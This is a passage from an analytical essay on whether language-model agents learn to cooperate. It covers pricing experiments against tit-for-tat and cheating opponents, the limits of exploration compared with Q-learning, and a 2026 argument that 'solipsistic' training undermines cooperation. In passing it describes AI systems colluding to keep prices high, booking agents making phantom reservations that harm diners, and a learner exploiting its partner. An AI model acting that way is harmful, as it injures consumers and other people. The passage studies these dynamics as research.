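In self-play, the model learned to set its price a fixed amount above its costs and ignore its rival. Against tit-for-tat, it learned that undercutting is unprofitable, but it never learned to punish undercutting because tit-for-tat never undercuts first. Two copies of this model keep prices high only because neither tries a cut. A model trained against an opponent that cheated did learn to respond to undercutting. Two copies of that model earned the same high profits as the tit-for-tat pair, so the two pairs couldn't be told apart by profits alone.

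Only four of nine runs against the cheater produced copies that kept prices high and punished a 10% price cut enough to make it unprofitable. Even in those pairs, cuts of up to 5% were profitable, so the copies weren't in equilibrium.

A costly price war would have deterred the cheater and earned the model more, but no language model discovered this strategy on its own. In each of the nine runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating. Q-learners, which try every price, learned the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed about 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the language model's responses with a price war, it learned the strategy in all four runs. In three of those runs, however, it started price wars only in situations similar to the ones where Tran and Yu had forced them.

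The convergence theorems for tabular Q-learning assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. A language model mainly tries what its earlier training makes likely, so it can fail to find a profitable strategy. This limits how far the tabular results apply to language models.

### Can training against a fixed world produce cooperation?

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of building AI systems has the same flaw as computing a best reply to a fixed partner. Developers train on existing text, optimize against a fixed model of human preferences and test on fixed benchmarks. After deployment, people, institutions and other algorithms adjust to the system, so the conditions it was trained for no longer hold. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, competing booking systems make phantom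 restaurant reservations, restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a table.

Trivedi and colleagues call optimization "self-undermining" when a change that improves results in training makes them worse in deployment. If θ stands for the numbers that define a policy, the condition is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}}<0$$

where J_train is the policy's payoff if others behave as they did in the past, and J_deploy is its payoff once they have responded.

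The earlier example of a reciprocating player and a gradient learner meets this condition if the partner learns fast enough. Training with the partner held fixed would make the player reciprocate less, even though the partner's learning makes it worth reciprocating more.

According to Trivedi and colleagues, the property holds whenever other agents respond strongly to the policy and their adaptations harm whoever deployed it. The second condition matters more, since a strong response could just as well help. Consider a stag hunt that pays 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Against a fixed partner that cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 2 on average and defecting earns 1.5, so training favors cooperation. An adapting partner then gains by cooperating more, and both can reach 4. The argument is therefore much stronger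 for social dilemmas than for all settings where others adapt.

The training experiments also complicate the claim, because the models Piche and colleagues used cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma before they trained against a responding partner than afterwards. Exposure to other learners can therefore reduce cooperation as well as create it. Trivedi and colleagues could reply that the original cooperation wasn't robust, which is supported by how easily a new learner exploited GPT-OSS-120B.

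Part of the disagreement is about what "cooperation" means. Trivedi and colleagues define it as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, so no single model can have that property, however it was trained. Their claim is easier to test if we ask whether a policy trained against fixed partners still earns a good payoff, for itself and others, after those partners adapt.

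Retraining a system whenever others respond does not solve the problem if each update is only a best reply to the latest behavior. This is the same process of taking turns that led two tit-for-tat players from 30 each to 0. A more capable system might instead predict the responses, but Trivedi and colleagues argue that the others will be predicting it too, and that the resulting regress has to stop somewhere. This seems too pessimistic for small games, since the shaper learned from experience to anticipate its partner's learning. However, it used that ability to exploit its partner until its own rewards favored cooperation.

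The most serious objection is that developers can train models against varied partners that adapt. Weis and colleagues trained small networks to cooperate this way, and Wolfe and Plotkin found that a population of gradient learners did better when its members learned at different speeds. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge such research but say it remains peripheral to how developers build leading models. They also call for testing systems against partners that adapt, so the objection partly supports their proposal.

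Training with varied partners may not be enough to make language models cooperate. Without Advantage Alignment, Qwen became greedy even when it played earlier versions of itself, and the pricing model learned to punish only when its partner did something it could punish. Neither experiment used a broad pool of adapting partners, so that approach, which worked for small networks, remains largely untested on language models.
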